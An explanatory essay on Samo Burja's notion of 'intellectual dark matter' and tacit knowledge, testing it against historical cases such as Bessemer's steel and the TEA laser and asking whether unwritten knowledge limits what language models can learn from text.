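# Samo Burja's "intellectual dark matter" and whether unwritten knowledge limits what language models can learn

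## Burja's theory of lost, secret and tacit knowledge

"Intellectual dark matter" is Samo Burja's name for knowledge that the public cannot see but can infer, because institutions could not work without it. Some of it has been lost, some is kept as trade or state secrets, and some is know-how that skilled people use every day but have not put into words. The idea comes from Burja's work on why some institutions function and others fail. It is also relevant to language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, because they learn first of all from text, and this knowledge is largely missing from the text that anyone can collect.

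Burja is the founder of Bismarck Analysis, a San Francisco firm that, according to the Foresight Institute's profile, *Samo Burja*, analyses institutions for clients in North America and Europe. His wider account of history is called great founder theory. Burja (2020), in *Why I'm Writing a Book*, sums it up as the claim that society rests on a small number of working institutions, which exceptional individuals founded. His manuscript *Great Founder Theory*, revised the same year, adds that the remaining institutions are imperfect imitations of these few. Outsiders can copy an institution's offices, titles and procedures more easily than they can learn what its members know.

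### The inference from visible effects

The name comes from astronomy. Galaxies spin too fast for the gravity of their visible matter to hold them together, so astronomers infer that they also contain a great deal of mass that nobody can see. Burja reasons in the same way about institutions that plainly work. For example, if the public record does not explain enough to run a factory that makes advanced microchips, the people inside must know something more.

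Philosophers call this inference to the best explanation, and it is only as strong as the case against rival explanations. In Palladium's *Digital Salon with Samo Burja* (2020), Burja allowed that a better theory of gravity might one day show dark matter to be an illusion. He thought the case for intellectual dark matter was stronger, because it rests on things that can be shown to exist. That is fair for trade and military secrets, since some eventually come out, but it does not establish how much hidden knowledge there is. Astronomers can calculate missing mass from how fast galaxies rotate, but nobody has a comparable measure of the knowledge that a ministry or a chip factory needs. A mistaken theory of institutions could also make knowledge seem to be missing when it is not. For example, a firm may prosper because it holds a monopoly, or because it draws on public knowledge so scattered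 that no outsider has pieced it together.

Burja sorts intellectual dark matter into three kinds. Lost knowledge is what people once knew but nobody knows now. Proprietary knowledge is what its holders could share but keep secret for advantage. Tacit knowledge is know-how that a person uses but has not put into words, or cannot.

What counts as dark depends on who is looking. In the conversation with Palladium, Burja's example of a state secret was the atomic bomb as the Soviet Union saw it in 1946; to the physicists who had built it, of course, nothing about it was dark. (The date is a little unlucky. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the bomb project, had passed details of the design to Soviet intelligence the year before, which suggests how quickly a secret of the writable sort can travel.)

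The three kinds of knowledge also overlap. Burja asked his hosts to consider the tricks a top mathematician uses to reach results. The mathematician could write some of them down but chooses not to, which makes them something like a personal trade secret. Burja said nobody could ever put the others into words. He also counted a surgeon's handling of the scalpel as a tacit skill, and claimed that an extremely good surgeon and a mediocre one differ by orders of magnitude, though he cited no figures. Tacit knowledge can become lost knowledge within one generation if a master dies before an apprentice has learned the craft.

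### How a tradition can die while people read its books

In a chapter posted on the discussion forum LessWrong, Burja defines a tradition of knowledge as a body of knowledge that successive generations have worked on. It may be a school of philosophy, a set of religious rituals or the way senior engineers understand a piece of software. A tradition is living if the people who receive it understand it, as cryptographers do theirs, even if they are wrong about some things. It is dead if only its outward forms survive. Burja's examples are scholars who can recite Aristotle but cannot argue as he did, and monks who chant the instructions for meditation instead of meditating. A tradition is lost if its holders left neither successors nor any substantial record, as happened with the Cathars, a medieval Christian sect whose theology survives only in its critics' accounts.

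Burja uses the example of a craftsman who carves wooden toy horses to explain how a tradition can die even though its texts survive. The craftsman writes down instructions for making the horse and believes he has passed on his skill. He describes how to move the tools but leaves out how hard to press. The pressure matters just as much, but he never noticed that he knew it. Burja calls this kind of knowledge an implicit model. A teacher who doesn't realise he has one will not pass it on, and someone reading the instructions can't tell that anything is missing.

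A tradition can also lose its generating principles, the methods that produced its knowledge, such as deductive reasoning. Pupils who learn only the results can do little more than repeat them, because they need the methods to check old results, recover lost ones and find new ones. No generation passes on everything it knows, so without these methods each generation leaves the next with somewhat less knowledge. Burja holds that generating principles must pass implicitly from person to person if pupils are to truly acquire them. He still praises attempts to state them explicitly, such as Mortimer Adler's *How to Read a Book* (1940).

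This kind of decline is hard to spot from within because of what Burja calls counterfeit understanding, in which students appear to understand a subject but are only reproducing the teacher's statements. He thinks standardised examinations worsen the problem because pupils become good at the examination itself, and he would have masters of the subject change the standards from time to time. Even a master may be bad at judging what a student is thinking. A country can also disguise lost knowledge as a decision. For example, a country that has forgotten how to make swords may claim that modern combat favours spears, and the loss may not become apparent until it faces an army with swords.

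His remedy is to look for actual chains of masters and apprentices and compare their work for shared methods and concepts. He points to Kongō Gumi, a Japanese construction firm that dates from 578, whose owning family has adopted sons-in-law as apprentices and eventual heirs. This is sensible advice, but it depends heavily on the judgment of whoever applies it. Burja says the deconstructionist tradition in Western universities is dead because most of the professors who now teach it lack its founders' intimate knowledge of the structures they take apart, but he offers no test of this that those professors would have to accept.

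A reader who commented on the post raised a different objection, that Burja conflates whether a tradition has preserved its original knowledge with whether it is productive today. Modern mathematics flourishes, yet it would not help anyone work out how Archimedes would have approached a modern problem. The objection seems right. Scholars may lose a founder's way of thinking while their field becomes more productive, so showing that a tradition is dead does not by itself show that the field has declined.

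### Polanyi's older idea

The idea of tacit knowledge goes back to Michael Polanyi (1891–1976), a physical chemist from Budapest who later turned to social science and philosophy at the University of Manchester. His best-known statement of it is that "we can know more than we can tell". *Michael Polanyi and tacit knowledge* (Smith, 2003) traces this line to the opening pages of *The Tacit Dimension*, a short book based on lectures at Yale.

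Polanyi (1962) observes in *Tacit Knowing* that a cyclist may have no idea how he keeps his balance, or an entirely wrong idea, and still ride. Polanyi explains this by distinguishing two kinds of awareness. A batsman has focal awareness of the ball, which he attends to, and subsidiary awareness of the bat, whose feel he relies on. He cannot be aware of the bat in both ways at once, so if he looks at it, he misses the stroke. People therefore know the parts of a skill only through the whole they contribute to, and cannot inspect those parts while performing the skill.

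Polanyi found support in the experimental psychology of the time. Richard Lazarus and Robert McCleary showed subjects nonsense syllables in brief flashes and followed certain syllables with an electric shock. The subjects soon began to anticipate the shock, but when questioned they named the wrong syllables. Ralph Hefferline and colleagues had a subject learn to silence an unpleasant noise with a muscle twitch too slight to feel. The subjects in both experiments knew something they could not tell, but the experimenters could tell it because they had the list of shock syllables and could detect the twitch by amplifying the muscle's electric current a million times. Polanyi accepted this, and wrote that motion studies can identify some of the movements that make up a skill. His point was that people have the skill before anyone has made the study.

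Polanyi also made an argument about the learner, which no amplifier affects. Written instructions work only if the pupil makes an intelligent effort to carry them out, so they do not fully define what the pupil has to do. A pupil who succeeds has discovered something the teacher could not say. Medical students can read the symptoms of a disease in a textbook, but the knowledge is useless to them until they learn to apply it at the bedside. Adding more instructions does not help, because the pupil has to interpret those too. Polanyi concluded that all understanding is tacit, including the understanding of a plain sentence. That may be true, but it is too broad for Burja's purpose, because it no longer separates the knowledge in a published textbook from a carver's skill.

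### Unwritten and unwritable

Burja has defined tacit knowledge in two ways, which correspond to Polanyi's two arguments, without remarking on the difference. His 2020 manuscript defines it as knowledge "not transmitted in written form". His essay *The YouTube Revolution in Knowledge Transfer* (2019) defines it as knowledge that nobody can properly transmit by verbal or written instruction, like the ability to create great art or to assess a startup. Only the manuscript's definition includes knowledge that people could write down but haven't, such as a family recipe.

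Even the example of the toy-horse carver is ambiguous. As Burja tells the story, the pressure of the tools is merely unwritten, because the carver overlooked it and an observer with a force gauge could add it to the instructions. Polanyi's question about the gap is whether an apprentice who read the figure could then press correctly. The essay's list of tacit skills is just as mixed, since it includes heart surgery alongside cooking and housekeeping, which people have long learned partly from books.

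Harry Collins, a sociologist of science, separated several of these cases in 2010. As *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (2026) summarizes his scheme, relational tacit knowledge is tacit for contingent reasons, so it can later become explicit. A guild's secrets and the family recipe would belong here. Somatic tacit knowledge is held in the body, and Collins thought people could make it explicit in one sense, by building a machine that reproduces the performance. People have collective tacit knowledge by belonging to a society, and he did not expect words or machines to capture it in the foreseeable future.

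In Collins's scheme, riding a bicycle is somatic knowledge. Physicists can in principle explain it fully, and the only obstacle is that no rider could compute the rules fast enough to use them. *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones* (2026) rejects that kind of explanation and treats such knowledge as impossible to write down for structural reasons, whereas on Collins's account there is simply too much of it. Better recording tools and more computing power will gradually overcome a problem of quantity, but never a structural one.

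The same distinction determines whether more text can fill a gap in the knowledge of a machine that learns from text. If the knowledge is merely unwritten, somebody can interview the expert, publish the secret or pay the carver to think harder about his hands, and the machine can then read the result. If the knowledge is unwritable, more text of the same sort will not supply all of it, but a machine may still acquire in some other way what people cannot write out as rules. Burja's 2019 essay is largely about how video lets learners reproduce part of the relation between master and apprentice, as a Kenyan javelin thrower did with recordings of a Norwegian champion. The title of the paper that takes the structural view describes language models as having valuable abilities that nobody can explain.

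### Burja on automation, and how a language model learns

Burja touched on automation in the manuscript, more than two years before the release of ChatGPT. He wrote that simple jobs lie near the edge of what can be automated, while critical jobs require a great deal of tacit knowledge. He also wrote that law firms, which guard their expertise closely, can hand the search for precedents to machine learning because the search is not part of the knowledge they guard. The example fits his theory well, since most precedents are published judgments that a program can read as easily as a junior lawyer can. It is a weaker guide to where automation stops, because Burja was describing which tasks a firm would willingly give up, and a machine may be able to learn tasks the firm would rather keep.

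A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with a great many adjustable numbers. Its developers first gather a training corpus, a very large collection of web pages, books, articles and computer code. Software splits this text into short pieces, and the network reads a passage and assigns a probability to every piece that might come next. The software then adjusts the numbers slightly to make the piece that actually follows more likely. After an enormous number of these adjustments, the network can continue a text on almost any subject. At this stage it depends on what people have recorded in the corpus, and people have not written down or even said everything they know, as Simić, Olarte Martinez, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Semantic Web and Creative AI*. Many developers add images, sound or video to the text. They then train the model further on examples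 of good answers and on people's ratings of its replies. They also use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks such as solving a mathematical problem or repairing a program, and software adjusts it according to how well each attempt turns out. What a model learns from its own attempts need not have appeared in any document.

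## Historical cases of knowledge that documents failed to carry

The historical case for intellectual dark matter rests on episodes in which one group made something work and outsiders could not reproduce it. What finally solved the problem is usually the best clue to why they failed. If the outsiders needed time beside an experienced practitioner, the documents probably left out tacit skill. If they needed only a frank answer or a leaked file, somebody was keeping a secret. If even the practitioner could not help and the solution had to wait for new research, nobody had the missing knowledge.

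### Bessemer's steel

In August 1856 the English inventor Henry Bessemer announced a way to make steel by blowing cold air through molten pig iron, the high-carbon metal from a blast furnace. Oxygen in the air burns off carbon and silicon, which heats the metal enough that the process needs no other fuel. Ironmasters paid £27,000 for licences within a month, but they could not get usable metal out of their converters. Writers on tacit knowledge often tell the story as a parable in which Bessemer had to open his own steelworks because he knew how to make the process work but could not explain it to his customers. That version would fit Burja's theory well.

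The chemistry suggests a different explanation. Bessemer had bought the iron for his experiments from a London founder, who happened to send him a kind that suited the process. His licensees used ordinary British pig iron, which contained enough phosphorus to make the steel brittle. Most iron ore contains some phosphorus, as Kiel University's *Steel Revolution* explains. Bessemer's process could not remove it, but the older puddling furnace did, so the ironmasters had no particular reason to expect trouble.

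A lack of tacit skill is also a poor explanation for what happened at the ironworks. The chemist at the Dowlais works in Wales read Bessemer's paper in *The Times*, improvised a converter in a shed and got results that persuaded the trustees to pay £10,000 for a licence, so he had evidently understood the instructions. Some of the licensees' trials then failed even though Bessemer attended them, which would be surprising if the workmen had lacked only his skill.

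According to Bishop's *The Beginnings of Cheap Steel*, Bessemer spent 1856 to 1859 tracing the causes of his early difficulties. He hired a professor of chemistry to analyse his materials, passed hydrogen through the metal and tried one flux after another, all without much result. Pure pig iron from Sweden finally worked. He then visited a company in Cumberland whose ore was very pure but whose iron was full of phosphorus, and found that its furnacemen were adding slag from Staffordshire puddling furnaces, which put the phosphorus back in. Once the cause had been discovered, written instructions were enough to fix the problem. Bessemer's chemist worked out a recipe without the slag and sent it to the company, which used it to make the first 100 tons of what became a standard brand of iron.

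The air blast also left oxygen in the metal. According to the reference publisher EBSCO, the metallurgist Robert Mushet solved that problem in 1856 by adding pig iron rich in manganese, so this fix also had to be discovered. The process did take some skill, since operators judged how far the blast had gone by looking at the flame, until light-sensitive instruments replaced them in that task. But the licensees failed mainly because they lacked knowledge that nobody had yet, including Bessemer, rather than because they lacked that skill. The missing knowledge was therefore not dark matter in Burja's sense.

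### Von Braun's team and the F-1 engine

After the Second World War, the United States took in Wernher von Braun and many of the engineers who had built Germany's V-2 missile. Von Braun later directed the development of the Saturn V, the rocket that carried astronauts to the Moon. Burja argues that the United States benefited from the engineers rather than from captured blueprints, because the engineers had know-how that the drawings did not contain.

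This is plausible, but talent and money would also explain the result. Von Braun's engineers were unusually able, and the Apollo programme had far more money than earlier rocket builders. The Soviet Union got few of the senior Germans and still launched the first satellite, in 1957, led by its own engineers. An American company, Rocketdyne, built the F-1 engines that powered the Saturn V's first stage. Separating tacit knowledge from talent and funding would require a capable, well-funded team that had the documents and the hardware but not the original people.

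NASA came fairly close to running that experiment in 2013, when it was looking for a booster for a new heavy rocket. The F-1 burned liquid oxygen and refined kerosene. SpaceRef, a space news site, reported that NASA's youngest engineers had less experience with this mixture because recent American engines, such as the Space Shuttle's, burned hydrogen. A team at the Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama removed the gas generator, which powers the engine's fuel pump, from a stored F-1 and got a second from the Smithsonian's air and space museum. Space.com's *Blast from the Past* describes how the engineers took old parts apart, scanned them to make design drawings and, on 10 January, fired a gas generator for 20 seconds while modern instruments recorded its performance and combustion. NASA's *World's Most Powerful Engine Blazes Path for Space Launch System Advanced Propulsion* announced further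 tests beyond the limits of the Apollo era.

People who had not built the engine could therefore learn a good deal about it from the hardware, which preserved details that its makers never thought to write down. But the team fired a part that Apollo-era workers had made rather than manufacturing a new engine, so the test does not show how much of the original welders' and machinists' skill had been lost. NASA's managers clearly did not think reading was enough. One manager, Chris Crumbly, said that hands-on work with the old engine helped make the staff "smart buyers" of what industry offered.

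### Collins and the laser builders

The best independent evidence comes from Harry Collins, the sociologist who distinguished relational, somatic and collective tacit knowledge. In 1974 he published a study of laboratories trying to copy the TEA (transversely excited atmospheric) laser, which sends a high-voltage discharge through gas at roughly normal air pressure or above. Earlier carbon dioxide lasers had used gas at low pressure. A Canadian defence laboratory developed the TEA laser in the late 1960s and kept it secret until 1970, when brief details appeared in print. Physicists elsewhere then began building their own.

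Collins interviewed scientists at British laboratories that were trying to build the laser and traced where each group got its information. He found that nobody had built a working laser from written sources alone. Every group that succeeded had been in personal contact with people who had already built one. Talking to an intermediary who knew about the laser but had never made it work did not help, and even talking freely with a successful builder did not guarantee success.

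Contact with a practitioner made the difference here, as it had not for Bessemer's licensees. But what passed between the laboratories may still have been possible to write down. Some of the scientists were competitors, who answered questions truthfully but volunteered nothing. Other details stayed out of the papers because nobody realised they mattered. The length of one electrical lead was critical, for example, and a visitor who copied the layout of a working laser could get it right without either side noticing. The toy-horse carver had the same problem, and a single sentence can fix it once someone notices the missing detail. The study is strong evidence that expert readers could not build a working laser from the papers they had, but weaker evidence that no paper could have been good enough, especially as the inventors had published so little.

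### A javelin thrower and his recordings

Julius Yego, the javelin thrower in Burja's essay on video, could not find a coach in Kenya, where runners have most of the prestige. He watched YouTube videos of the Norwegian champion Andreas Thorkildsen, took thorough notes and imitated the fine details of his movements. Yego later won gold at the 2015 World Championships and silver at the 2016 Olympics.

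The dates in *The YouTube Revolution in Knowledge Transfer* slightly complicate the example. Yego got a coach six months before the 2012 Olympics, so both medals came more than three years after he began receiving expert help. The recordings can still take much of the credit for getting him to the Olympics. But he had also been practising for over a decade, and after every throw he could see how far the javelin had gone, which was feedback Thorkildsen's videos could not give him.

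Commoncog's *How to Use YouTube to Learn Tacit Knowledge* (2020) provides some wider evidence. The Malaysian judo coach Oon Yeoh interviewed players from many countries and noticed that those from strong judo nations watched few videos, while those from weak ones watched a lot. This suggests that video works as a substitute for coaching, though people who can get coaching seem to prefer it. Oon advises watching many examples of one throw, including failed attempts, and looking for what varies.

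The same article gives an example of what this kind of observation can reveal. When top judo players demonstrate a throw called uchimata, they lift the opponent with the hip. In competition, many of them use a simpler method, lifting the opponent's leg with their own and tilting. The players had not explained this, and their demonstrations were misleading. A YouTube analyst explained the difference clearly in 2015, 133 years after judo was founded.

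Burja rightly limits his claim to skills that are "visually apparent", because a camera can record a surgeon's hands but not the surgeon's reasons for cutting in one place rather than another. He is less convincing when he argues that free online university courses failed because few people can learn without someone to imitate. He notes that 95% of enrolled students did not complete a single course, but many people who enrol in such courses never start them, so their failure to finish is no evidence about what the courses can teach.

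### Secrets, luck and fraud

Bessemer's bronze powder is a much better example of hidden knowledge than his steel. As a younger man he worked out how to make the powder, which was used in gold paint and had until then been a German secret. He could have written the whole method down, but he had better reasons not to, and he did not patent it. Bishop describes how Bessemer designed almost automatic machinery, ran the plant with as few hired hands as possible and kept the process to himself for some 40 years. Bessemer later acknowledged that the public had paid excessive prices for the powder and that no outsider had improved the machines in all that time.

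Burja's modern example of such secrecy is the Medallion Fund, run by the American firm Renaissance Technologies. The fund trades by computer and has made extraordinary profits for decades without disclosing its methods, so Burja infers that the firm knows things about markets that the public does not. Much of that knowledge is presumably written down as program code.

When Burja posted an extract from his argument on LessWrong, the discussion turned to whether the fund's results might be luck or fraud, since fraud would look much the same from outside. A reply based on a quick look at Wikipedia argued that luck was mostly ruled out because the fund was 20 years old, and fraud was mostly ruled out because it was open only to current and past employees and their families.

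The point about fraud is reasonable, because swindlers normally need other people's money. Luck is harder to rule out, because nobody picked this fund at random. If beating the market were a coin toss each year, any particular fund would have about a one-in-a-million chance of doing it 20 years running, but the chance that at least one of 10,000 funds would do it is about one in a hundred. That is still low enough to make skill the better explanation, but it doesn't show how much of the profit comes from hidden knowledge rather than other advantages, such as faster computers or cheaper borrowing.

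Scientists can sometimes resolve this kind of doubt by working together, but outsiders cannot observe Renaissance's trading. For years Western laboratories could not reproduce a Moscow team's measurements on sapphire crystals, and they grew suspicious of the results. Collins reported in 2001 that trust returned only after Russian and Western scientists made the measurements together.

### Cases chosen because transmission failed

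The doubts about Medallion apply more widely, because intellectual dark matter is hard to disprove. If outsiders cannot copy an institution, a proponent can say that its knowledge is hidden. If they later succeed, the proponent can say that the knowledge has leaked, and if the institution declines, that it has been lost. Any of these explanations may be true, but they cannot be tested unless someone specifies in advance which kind of knowledge is missing and what would supply it. This is possible in at least some cases. If the Bessemer trials failed for lack of tacit knowledge, the inventor's presence should have rescued them, and it did not.

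The choice of cases is also a problem. People remember Bessemer's licensees and the laser builders because documents failed them, whereas people rarely tell stories about documents that worked. Bishop's history includes an exception. In 1839 Josiah Heath patented the addition of a manganese compound to steel, which cut the price of good steel in Sheffield by 30 to 40 percent. A gap in the patent's wording let the steelmakers adopt his process without paying him. Heath's knowledge spread easily, which is presumably why nobody uses his case to illustrate tacit knowledge.

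Studies of many firms don't rely on a single memorable story. Zucker and Darby, of the University of California, Los Angeles, concluded from statistical estimates that the most successful high-technology firms work near the edge of science, where high levels of tacit knowledge keep imitators out. But the measures they list, such as star scientists' publications, research grants and patents, are indirect signs of what a firm's staff know, so their conclusion, too, is partly inferred from the firms' success.

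These cases cannot support Burja's larger claim that hidden knowledge dwarfs visible knowledge in scope and importance, because that is a claim about proportions. To test it, an investigator would have to choose a sample of published methods before anyone knew how they had fared, then count how often competent readers could use them. Even Collins, who followed a whole group of laboratories, studied only one device, which was new and difficult.

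The people in these cases also had only a handful of documents to read. Bessemer's licensees had a patent and a newspaper report, and the laser builders had a few short articles. Their failures are little evidence of what a reader could infer by comparing millions of documents, where a fact missing from one paper may appear in a repair manual, a lawsuit or a complaint to a supplier. Such a reader might have worked out from general electrical engineering that the laser's lead had to be short. But no one reading in 1856 could have found the chemical analyses that Bessemer had yet to commission.

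## The argument that text limits language models, and the replies

A language model comes closer than any person to being a reader who can compare millions of documents. The argument that it will still miss much of what skilled people know has four steps:

1. Much of the knowledge that skilled work and working institutions depend on is in no text.
2. A language model learns from text.
3. So the model lacks that knowledge.
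4. So its abilities have a ceiling, which more text and larger networks will not raise.

Burja accepts the first step of the argument, and businesses have stated the other steps most bluntly. The software company Zoho argues that AI can only repurpose explicit knowledge, because training data contains only what people have already articulated. It adds that software can never have the lived experience that tacit knowledge comes from. The market research firm IDC (2026) gives the example of a senior underwriter who senses a bad risk before she looks at any data, and says such knowledge "by definition" never gets into a database.

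Defining tacit knowledge as whatever is missing from the data makes the third step true but nearly trivial. Nobody has written down the underwriter's hunch, but her employer has probably kept the applications she saw, her decisions and the claims that followed. Someone who compared them might work out what she was reacting to, even if she could not explain it.

Some gaps in the training corpus have little to do with tacit knowledge. *Generative AI Has Access to a Small Slice of Human Knowledge* points to languages such as Hindi and Swahili, which have hundreds of millions of speakers but a small share of the data. It also points to oral traditions and embodied practice. More text would help with Hindi much more than with a craft that nobody has described.

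### Burja's own remarks on AI

Burja's remarks about AI are looser than the four-step argument and partly conflict with it. In one long interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *AI Live Players*, given during Kamala Harris's 2024 presidential campaign, he doubted the "scaling laws", the regular improvement developers had seen as they gave models more data and computing power. He said there had been so many deviations that this was "perhaps not quite the correct hypothesis". He reasoned that nobody had a good theory of why the models worked, so progress could hit a scientific barrier at any point. He did not blame the limits of text, though he came closer to doing so when he said he seldom used AI because it gave him the consensus in a field, while his job was to find where the consensus was wrong.

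In June 2026, Burja recorded *The AI Boom Is Actually an Industrial Revolution*. He said people "overestimate the importance of the word" and underestimate intelligence trained on other data. His example was Waymo's driverless taxis, which he considered no less intelligent than a chatbot. His view supports the idea that text leaves a lot out, but it weakens the fourth step as a claim about AI in general, since the taxis are AI too.

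Burja expected a real AI revolution in most of the futures that go well, but he put the odds that the present civilisation will reach the singularity, a point of runaway technological progress, at only 30%. One reason was that societies lose knowledge. He thought it far from certain that this civilisation could preserve its practical engineering knowledge, despite having vastly more documentation than any before it. The concern that people may need hidden knowledge to keep building AI is separate from whether AI can learn that knowledge.

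### Judgments that experts reach in conversation

Harry Collins, the sociologist who studied the laser builders, makes a more specific case with Thorne in *Large language models and scientific discourse* (Collins and Thorne, 2026). They revisit a 2014 study in which scientists explained why they had ignored a "fringe science" paper about gravitational waves. The scientists had relied largely on tacit knowledge built up through mostly spoken discussion within closed groups of experts.

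A fringe paper may have equations, references and a confident abstract like any other. Experts who think it worthless have little reason to publish a refutation, so someone who has only the literature may find the paper but no reply. Clues in the literature, such as a lack of citations, take years to build up. Collins and Thorne therefore say that a model's understanding is insecure in the early stages of knowledge-making, before much of the discussion has reached print.

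They write that language models "cannot or do not currently access" such discussion, which conflates two different claims. If models only lack access at present, a laboratory could record its meetings and train a model on the transcripts. The claim that models cannot have access implies that belonging to the group involves something a transcript leaves out.

Collins's own research suggests that talk can teach a great deal. Starting in the mid-1990s, he spent years among gravitational-wave physicists and learned to discuss detector design with them. He drew partly on this fieldwork for the idea of interactional expertise, which is fluency in the language of a practice without the ability to carry it out. *Expertise revisited I* (2016) discusses this idea and considers a finding that people with more practical immersion understand a field better. It argues that these people have usually heard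 more of the talk as well, so the finding is weak evidence that the practice itself made the difference. If talk was enough for Collins, a machine's lack of hands is not a sufficient reason to think it cannot understand physics.

Collins and Thorne also argue that improvements in models can come from changes in the text. In 2023 ChatGPT failed a variant of the Monty Hall puzzle, which concerns a prize behind one of three doors, but about a year later language models solved it. They attribute this to people writing about the variant in the meantime, or putting in corrections by hand, rather than to better reasoning. This may be right about a puzzle that people discussed online, but it is hard to disprove, because they can take a failure as evidence that the answer was not in the text and a later success as evidence that somebody has added it. A better test would use problems that nobody had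 solved.

*Can AI Make Scientific Breakthroughs?*, an essay by the physicist Georgescu and the emeritus Harvard professor Narayanamurti, discusses such problems and compares scientific knowledge to an iceberg. The tip is the published record, including about 170 million publications in one database. AI developers can openly read or have licensed a little under half of those. Below the tip are laboratory notebooks, manuals and technical reports, and below those is knowledge held only in people's memories. The essay emphasizes failures, which papers seldom record and which a newcomer may hear about only from a technician over lunch.

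The essay offered the absence of major AI breakthroughs as evidence. It treated mathematics as an apparent exception, since language models had already solved some of the problems compiled by the mathematician Paul Erdős, and attributed this partly to how thoroughly mathematical research is documented. A reader who replied on the website of the Cosmos Institute, which published the essay, argued instead that in mathematics and programming a machine can try something, fail and try again, because it can run the code or have software check the proof. Another complained that the essay ignored major discoveries AI had already made in other fields, such as biology and physics. A third objected that the essay conflates tacit knowledge with the need for experiment. This criticism is fair, because nobody knew about the phosphorus, so no technician could have told Bessemer about it.

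### How much a text can teach

Information theory makes the limit exact. Let K be a piece of knowledge, T the text it has helped to shape, and θ the adjustable numbers in the model after training. The mutual information I(K;T) is the number of bits by which reading the text would, on average, reduce an ideal reader's uncertainty about K. If the model learns about K only through T, then

I(K;θ) ≤ I(K;T)

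Training cannot give the model more information about K than the text contains. This is called the data-processing inequality. It sets only a maximum, and a real model may learn much less.

Suppose a smith always quenches a blade (plunges it into water) when the steel glows a particular colour. To an outsider, eight colours are equally likely, so identifying the right one takes 3 bits, or three yes-or-no questions. The smith never names the colour and writes only "quench when ready". A corpus with a million copies of that instruction contains 0 bits about the colour, because the smith would have written the same words whichever colour was right.

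Now suppose the corpus contains 20 reports for each colour, and each report gives only the colour of the steel and whether the blade survived. Blades survive 95% of the time at the right colour and 50% at the others. The right colour will have about 19 survivals and each of the others about 10. At least one wrong colour would match or beat the right one by chance in only about one such corpus in 500. No sentence states the rule, but the reports together contain almost all of the 3 bits.

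The strongest part of Georgescu and Narayanamurti's case is that unreported failures can spoil this inference. If smiths wrote only about the blades that survived, 19 reports could come from 20 attempts at the right colour or from 38 at a wrong one. Even with complete reports, the model would learn only the name of the colour, not how to recognise it in the light of a forge or plunge the blade in cleanly.

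The inequality therefore supports a narrower version of the third step. A model trained only on text lacks the knowledge that left no usable trace in the text, which is less than all the knowledge nobody has stated. The fourth step also assumes that the job can't be done without the missing knowledge. A factory with a thermometer could find a good quenching temperature without knowing what colour any smith looked for.

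In mathematics, a theorem follows from its axioms, so a text that contains the axioms already determines the theorem. The difficulty is deriving it, and the inequality does not limit how much a model can derive.

### Rules that nobody states

Grammar is the best-known case of unstated rules that a model can learn from text. Most people follow the grammar of their own language without being able to explain it. Budding (2025) writes in *What Do Large Language Models Know?* that there is fairly robust evidence that language models learn and represent grammatical rules. Grammar books state some of these rules, but models are also trained on billions of sentences written by people who were following them.

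Burja seems to accept this. In *The AI Boom Is Actually an Industrial Revolution* he said that language models had "basically disproved" Noam Chomsky's approach to linguistics. Chomsky holds that children hear too little language to learn grammar without innate knowledge. Burja's claim is too strong, because language models are trained on far more language than a child hears, but it does imply that a machine can learn from examples what nobody has explained to it.

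The same may be true of much else that people write. In the talk *Aware of All Internet Traditions* (2026), the statistician Cosma Shalizi argues that much of human culture is formulaic and that formulas are traditions. Someone writing a letter of condolence or a grant application usually follows a pattern learned from other examples, and a model can learn it the same way. Burja would presumably call a tradition dead if only its formulas survived. The harder question is whether a model can also recover the generating principles behind the examples. One test is to give it cases unlike any in its corpus, which a model with only counterfeit understanding should fail to handle.

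This reply works only if the knowledge affected what people wrote often enough to leave a pattern. It works well for grammar, which affects every sentence, but would have worked badly for the TEA laser in 1970, when little about it was in print.

### Tacit knowledge inside the network

Budding replies differently, arguing that language models can have tacit knowledge of their own. She takes her definition from the philosopher Martin Davies, who proposed in 1990 that a system knows a rule tacitly if it does not represent the rule explicitly but has an internal structure that corresponds to the rule and guides its behaviour. The system need not look the rule up in a database, but behaving as the rule predicts is not enough, since several rules may fit the same behaviour.

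Davies set three conditions. The system's inputs and outputs must mean something. The system must handle all inputs that follow the same pattern, such as every sentence about where the Eiffel Tower is, with a single internal mechanism rather than a separate memorised response for each. Those inputs must also share a property that triggers the mechanism. Davies thought neural networks could not meet the third condition, because a network represents "coffee" slightly differently in "drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee". Budding replies that language models represent similar inputs by similar lists of numbers, and that this similarity is enough.

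Budding's main evidence is an experiment by Meng and colleagues, who changed some of the numbers inside a model so that its answers put the Eiffel Tower in a different city. Its answers to differently worded questions also changed, which suggests that one mechanism produced all the answers. Budding calls this evidence preliminary.

If she is right, Zoho is wrong to call tacit knowledge "structurally incompatible" with AI, at least in Davies's sense of the term. But Davies's definition concerns how a system stores knowledge, while Polanyi was concerned with what people cannot tell one another. The experiment involved the location of the Eiffel Tower, which many books give. It is evidence that a model can hold written knowledge in a tacit form, but it does not help to establish that the model has learned anything its sources left out.

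### Secrets and other relational knowledge

Collins's three kinds of tacit knowledge help show what the remaining replies can achieve. Relational knowledge, such as trade secrets and details nobody thought to mention, should be the easiest to obtain, since an AI developer can buy it or ask for it. Georgescu and Narayanamurti suggest that AI could help laboratories document their failures, with electronic notebooks and programs that collate the records into guides.

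Rival firms already obtain secrets by hiring people. Burja said in *The AI Boom Is Actually an Industrial Revolution* that the Chinese chipmaker SMIC employs retired engineers from its Taiwanese competitor TSMC. He also thought that AI companies' own secrets soon become industry secrets, because staff often move between the companies. If nobody will sell a secret, a machine may rediscover it, as Bessemer did with the German method for making bronze powder. Knowledge lost without a trace can only be rediscovered.

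Models can still be trained on knowledge that is kept secret. The host of the same interview said that hedge funds that trade by computer are training transformers, the type of network behind language models, on market data they have collected over decades. The funds do not intend to let outsiders use the results. In this case, secrecy limits who benefits from the model more than what the model can learn, so a chatbot's inability to describe a firm's methods is poor evidence about what AI could do inside the firm.

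### Bodily skill

Somatic knowledge, the kind held in the body, is a more serious problem for a model that has only text. Video supplies some of what is missing. In *The YouTube Revolution in Knowledge Transfer*, Burja proposed that scientists publish far more video, because a camera captures things that experimenters "might not know that they know". Georgescu and Narayanamurti agree that filming is useful where equipment and procedures are standardised, but add that seeing something done is different from doing it. A film of the toy-horse carver would show where the knife went but not how hard he pressed. Developers can also record the force, by having an expert guide a robot's arm while sensors measure it.

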